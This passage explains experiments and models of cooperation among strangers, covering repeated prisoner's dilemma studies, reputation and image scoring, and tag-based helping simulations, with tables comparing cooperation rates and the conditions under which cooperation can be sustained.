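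This did not happen in practice, as the gap Dal Bó reported between lasting pairs and strangers shows. (The strangers' rate is 7.5 percent in this version of the study, rather than Dal Bó's 6.) The two groups started at similar rates, with 48 percent of students with fixed partners and 43 percent of the others cooperating in the first round. Smaller groups of six strangers did no better than groups of 14. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to changing partners mid-session, cooperation collapsed at once, and it rose just as quickly when they made the opposite switch.

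Many of these strangers would have cooperated if they had expected enough others to do so. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single round. Between half and about four fifths of each group gave a number, which averaged eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. Strangers therefore failed to cooperate partly because they expected too few others to, as did pairs when cooperation was possible but risky.

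*Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) found much more cooperation in groups of four. The payoffs were 30, 25, 10 and 5, and the chance of another round was 95 percent, far above the 44 percent that contagious punishment requires in a group this size. The table compares the two experiments.

| Experiment | Partners | What players could see or do | Cooperation |
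|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed | Own games | 55% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Changing, group of 14 | Own games | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Changing, group of 14 | Partner's last move | Under 20% |
| Camera and Casari | Changing, group of 4 | Own games | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari | Changing, group of 4 | Everyone's moves, without names | 58.6% |
| Camera and Casari | Changing, group of 4 | Own games, and could pay to punish | 74.2% |
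| Camera and Casari | Changing, group of 4 | Everyone's moves, with names | 81.5% |
| Camera and Casari | Changing, group of 14 | Own games | 23.6% |

Camera and Casari did not test fixed pairs, so their 59.5 percent cooperation rate does not show that strangers cooperate as much as fixed partners. Their payoffs also made cooperation more attractive than Duffy and Ochs's did, because defecting on a cooperator gained only 5 points, while mutual cooperation was worth 15 points more than mutual defection. Group size mattered too, because cooperation was far lower in Camera and Casari's groups of 14, although those players had only one game to learn from.

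Players in the groups of four met each of the others in about a third of the rounds, so "strangers" means people who could not recognise each other, rather than people who would never meet again. When players were identified by name, they could recognise a partner who had cheated them. They mostly defected against that person and kept cooperating with everybody else, including people who had cheated others. Players in the naming condition also had full public records, but most of the extra cooperation probably came from ordinary reciprocity between people who expected to meet again.

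The punishment option let players give up 5 points to take 10 from their current partner. A player who cares only about points would never use it, yet cooperators used it on 58 percent of the defectors they met. Those who punished continued cooperating 76 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for victims who did not. Being able to punish the defector apparently made people less inclined to retaliate against the next partner, whereas contagion depends on their doing so. But punishing used up points, and the groups achieved 65 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 60 percent without punishment.

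Cooperation among anonymous people may be easier to sustain when more of them witness each action. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, divided populations of 12 into new random groups in every round, and people cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs. A defection in a group of six affects five other people at once, so the defections it provokes should reach the original defector sooner.

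Economic historians have held that medieval trade fairs and the Maghribi traders, who did business around the Mediterranean, relied on institutions that spread news of who had cheated. Ellison observed that such institutions were not essential if contagious punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. The experimental results of Duffy and Ochs favour the historians' view.

### Knowing how a stranger has behaved

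Reputation lets people withhold cooperation only from those who cheat. In 1998 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this with an "image score", which rises by one when a player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses. Players help those whose score is high enough. The same two players rarely meet twice, so a helper's reward has to come from someone other than the person helped.

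The model assumes that players often know the score of the person asking for help. If q is the chance of knowing it, and the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, cooperation can last when q is greater than c/b. In a lasting pair, w, the chance of meeting again, had to be at least c/b, so the chance that a stranger knows one's past now plays the role of w.

Under image scoring, however, a player who refuses to help a free-rider loses a point, just like one who refuses to help a generous person. Anyone who cares about their own score therefore has a reason to help everybody, and then free-riders go unpunished.

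In 2000, Vincent Buskens and Jeroen Weesie asked who has to inform whom about abuses of trust. As Axelrod describes their model, people begin by trusting and never again trust someone who, as far as they know, has abused anyone's trust. Suppose a seller deals with ten buyers in rotation, one a day. The seller earns 3 points from an honest sale, 5 from cheating, and 1 when a buyer refuses to trust, and values each day's points at 90 percent of the previous day's. Cheating one buyer therefore gains the seller 2 points. If that buyer tells nobody, the seller loses 2 points every tenth day, a loss worth 1.1 points today, so cheating is still worthwhile. If the buyer tells one other person, who was due to deal with the seller five days later, the loss rises to 2.9 points and cheating leaves the seller worse off. If all ten buyers know, the loss is 18 points. News of cheating can therefore deter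 a seller without reaching every buyer, provided it reaches people the seller would soon have dealt with.

Heller and Mohlin assume much less knowledge. Their players see only a few moves, drawn at random from the current partner's past moves against others. Whether this can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Future partners may see the defection in either case, so the damage to the player's reputation is the same. If that damage deters players from defecting against someone with a clean record, it also deters them from defecting against someone with a bad one. Nobody then punishes defectors, so a bad record has no consequences and cooperation fails.

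If the sucker's payoff were −2 instead of 0, defecting would gain 3 points against a defector. If defecting did damage worth between 2 and 3 points, people would cooperate with those they trusted and punish those they did not. Heller and Mohlin prove that full cooperation is possible in such cases if players see at least two of their partner's past moves. Players cooperate when they see no defection, defect when they see two or more, and sometimes defect when they see one.

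Other kinds of information lead to other conditions, again for players who see at least two past games.

| What people see of a partner's past games | Cooperation is possible if | With the standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's moves | T − R < P − S | No (2 against 1) |
| Both players' moves, or only whether both cooperated | T − R < (R − S)/2 | No (2 against 1.5) |
| Only the partner's moves towards cooperators | Always | Yes |

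The last kind of information works best because it leaves out defections meant as punishment, so punishing does not harm the punisher's reputation. The experiments of Duffy and Ochs and of Camera and Casari do not test the condition in the first row, because in both, players gained the same amount by defecting whether their partner cooperated or defected.

Online marketplaces collect this kind of information centrally. Wolitzky describes how a bad rating on eBay can lose a seller business from buyers who have never dealt with that seller. Ratings are only useful if people give them honestly, and sellers used to retaliate against bad ratings by rating the buyer badly in return. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably for this reason. Cheats can also come back under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that a community can discourage this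 by making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Like the trust-building phase between new partners, this makes starting again less attractive, but honest newcomers have to accept the worse treatment too.

Money may partly replace reputation, because someone who accepts payment for helping a stranger doesn't need to know the stranger's past. In *Partners or strangers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2019) let people choose between partnerships and larger groups of strangers, in which they could earn more. Without money, people were reluctant to join the larger groups, and cooperation collapsed when they did. It recovered only where participants came to use a stable money.

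### Helping those who look alike

In 2001 Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod proposed a mechanism for cooperation that needs neither memory nor reputation. Each of the 100 agents in their simulation had a tolerance and an arbitrary mark, which was a number between 0 and 1. In each generation, an agent had three chances to help another agent chosen at random, and helped if their marks differed by no more than its own tolerance. The helper lost 0.1 points and the recipient gained 1. Agents then copied the mark and tolerance of higher scorers, with occasional random changes. They helped in about 74 percent of encounters.

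The marks had no meaning at first. They gained one because an agent that copied a successful helper took on both its mark and its tolerance, so agents with similar marks tended to help each other. This is assortment again, but by appearance instead of network position. Newcomers could still take over such a group if their marks were similar enough to attract help but they were too intolerant to return it. They then formed their own group.

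Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that agents could not refuse to help others with the same mark. Tolerance could not go below zero, and identical marks differ by zero, so even the least tolerant agent had to help. In a group where all marks are identical, an agent receives help three times on average and gives it three times, gaining 3 points and losing 0.3, for a score of 2.7. An agent that refused to help would score 3, and others would copy it. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse, cooperation broke down.

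Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod replied that it was reasonable in some situations to assume that agents always help their own kind. That may be so where helping and looking alike have a common cause, but it describes people poorly, since they can wear a group's badge and still cheat its members. The objection therefore greatly limits what the original model can explain. In 2004 Axelrod, Ross Hammond and Alan Grafen published a model in which agents could refuse to help their own kind, and cooperation still survived. Marks made it more selective, but lasting local ties again helped sustain it, since agents met their neighbours and their offspring settled nearby.

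The agents in the 2001 model help regardless of what will happen to them later. Community punishment and reputation still depend on a future with the community. In both, w is the chance of another round with anyone who might pass on the punishment or know about the offence. A trader who is about to leave town for good, or who can freely rejoin a website under a new name, has no such future to lose, however long the community lasts.
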